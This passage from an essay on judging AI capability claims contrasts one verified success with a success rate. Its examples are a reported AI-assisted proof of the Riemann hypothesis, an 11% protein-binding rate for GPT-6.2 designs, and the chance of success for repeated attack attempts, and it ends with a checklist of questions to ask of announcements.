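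An experiment could separate these factors by giving several mathematicians the same list of open problems, the same model and the same budget, and by also having the model try the list without help. If Alpöge did far better than the other mathematicians, his skill would be the likely reason. If the model did nearly as well by itself, the guidance would matter little.

The proof doesn't give us a useful success rate, because anyone with a subscription can ask a model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and nobody counts the failures. If people try famous problems on every new model, then *N* in the selection formula includes all their attempts, not just Alpöge's. Even if this had been the only attempt ever made, the Wilson interval for one success out of one would run from 21% to 100%, which is too wide to help predict the next result.

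Even without knowing the number of attempts, the proof is stronger evidence than a solution to an easy problem would be. Generations of mathematicians had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, so a lucky guess or a forgotten paper is a very unlikely explanation. Solving a hard problem is strong evidence of what the best AI-assisted work can achieve, even when it provides little evidence of how often such work succeeds.

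Persiflage argues that if AI improves as much over the next year as it did over the last, many results of similar significance should follow the Riemann proof. That prediction is reasonable, and it relies on the trend across many results. The proof by itself would be consistent with a long wait for the next one.

### Proteins with a denominator

Four days after Alpöge released the proof, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its general-purpose models can design new proteins through reasoning and code, a job usually done by specialized biology models. For each of five target molecules, laboratory tests found evidence that some proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs bound to the target. According to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, about 11% of the designs did so.

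A headline could have announced that AI had designed proteins that bind to five targets, which would be true and would sound like a perfect score. The 11% is more useful to a laboratory because it helps in planning an experiment. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that makes and tests 26 designs has a

1 − 0.89²⁶ ≈ 95%

chance of finding at least one that works. In practice the chance will vary by target. An average of 11% could hide one easy target and four on which almost every design failed, so a laboratory would want separate rates.

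Specialized models helped supply the protein sequences and choose the candidates, so the 11% success rate does not measure what GPT-6.2 would achieve unaided. To tell whether GPT-6.2 adds anything, a biologist would compare it with the specialized models on the same five targets. Even a protein that binds to its target may be useless as a medicine, because binding is only an early step in drug development.

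A laboratory can tolerate a success rate as low as 11% because it can test the designs and throw away the failures, so it mostly loses money and time. The same rate would be unacceptable in a tool that gave patients medical advice, because they couldn't safely test the advice first.

### When one success should count for more

The value of a single success depends on whether somebody can recognize it and pay for the failed attempts before it. A mathematician who checks proofs with Lean can let a model fail 99 times and keep the one correct proof, which is as good as any other. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a success costs *c*/*p* on average, so halving the success rate doubles the price. Even a very high price may be worth paying for a conjecture that people have failed to solve for decades.

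The same reasoning applies to dangerous abilities. Suppose that a model finds a working attack on a piece of software in 1% of its attempts. As a measure of reliability this is dismal, but an attacker who can try 300 times has a

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

chance of succeeding at least once. A software company that dismissed the model because of its 1% average would be making a serious mistake. For this kind of risk, one verified success should outweigh a poor average score.

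By contrast, a test that finds no success is weak evidence of safety. A model that fails 300 times in a row probably has a success rate below 1%, but an attacker who can make thousands of attempts may succeed even if the rate is much lower than that. The testers may also have used worse prompts or a smaller budget than the attacker will. Anyone who wants to rule out a dangerous ability has to try hard to bring it out, and should treat a low score as a reason to look further.

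Success rates still matter for danger when an attacker gets only one attempt or cannot tell a working plan from a broken one. Such an attacker is in much the same position as a patient using a chatbot. The cost of a success also matters. TechSpot reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for the Navier–Stokes problem, so that success was evidence only of what a rich company could do. An announcement of a dangerous ability should therefore include the cost and the amount of expert help. A high cost gives defenders time to prepare but no lasting protection, because it may fall quickly.

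In daily use, the same formula gives the chance of at least one serious mistake, which grows with the number of tasks. If an assistant makes a serious mistake in 1% of its tasks and nobody checks its work, a person who gives it 300 tasks has a 95% chance of at least one such mistake. An impressive demonstration doesn't lower that risk. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show that Claude can be trusted with a tax return, nor would a mistake in a tax return cast doubt on the proof. A taxpayer needs to know the error rate on tax returns, including the errors that a careful person would fail to notice.

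Most decisions fall between these cases. A programmer can run tests that catch many mistakes but not all of them, and an editor can check a quotation more easily than an argument. They can tolerate a low success rate on work they can check easily, but they need a high one on the rest, measured on work like their own. Two experts can therefore reasonably disagree about how useful the same model is.

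### Questions to ask of an announcement

- Does the claim require one success or a success rate?
- Who or what checked the result, and does the thing they checked match the headline?
- How many problems or attempts did the successes come from, and did the company report all of them?
- Who chose the problems, and did they choose before or after seeing the results?
- How much did the work cost, including the failed attempts?
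- Did people suggest ideas, correct the model or pick the best of several answers?
- How much of the solution was already in print?
- How do other models, or people, perform on the same problems with the same budget?
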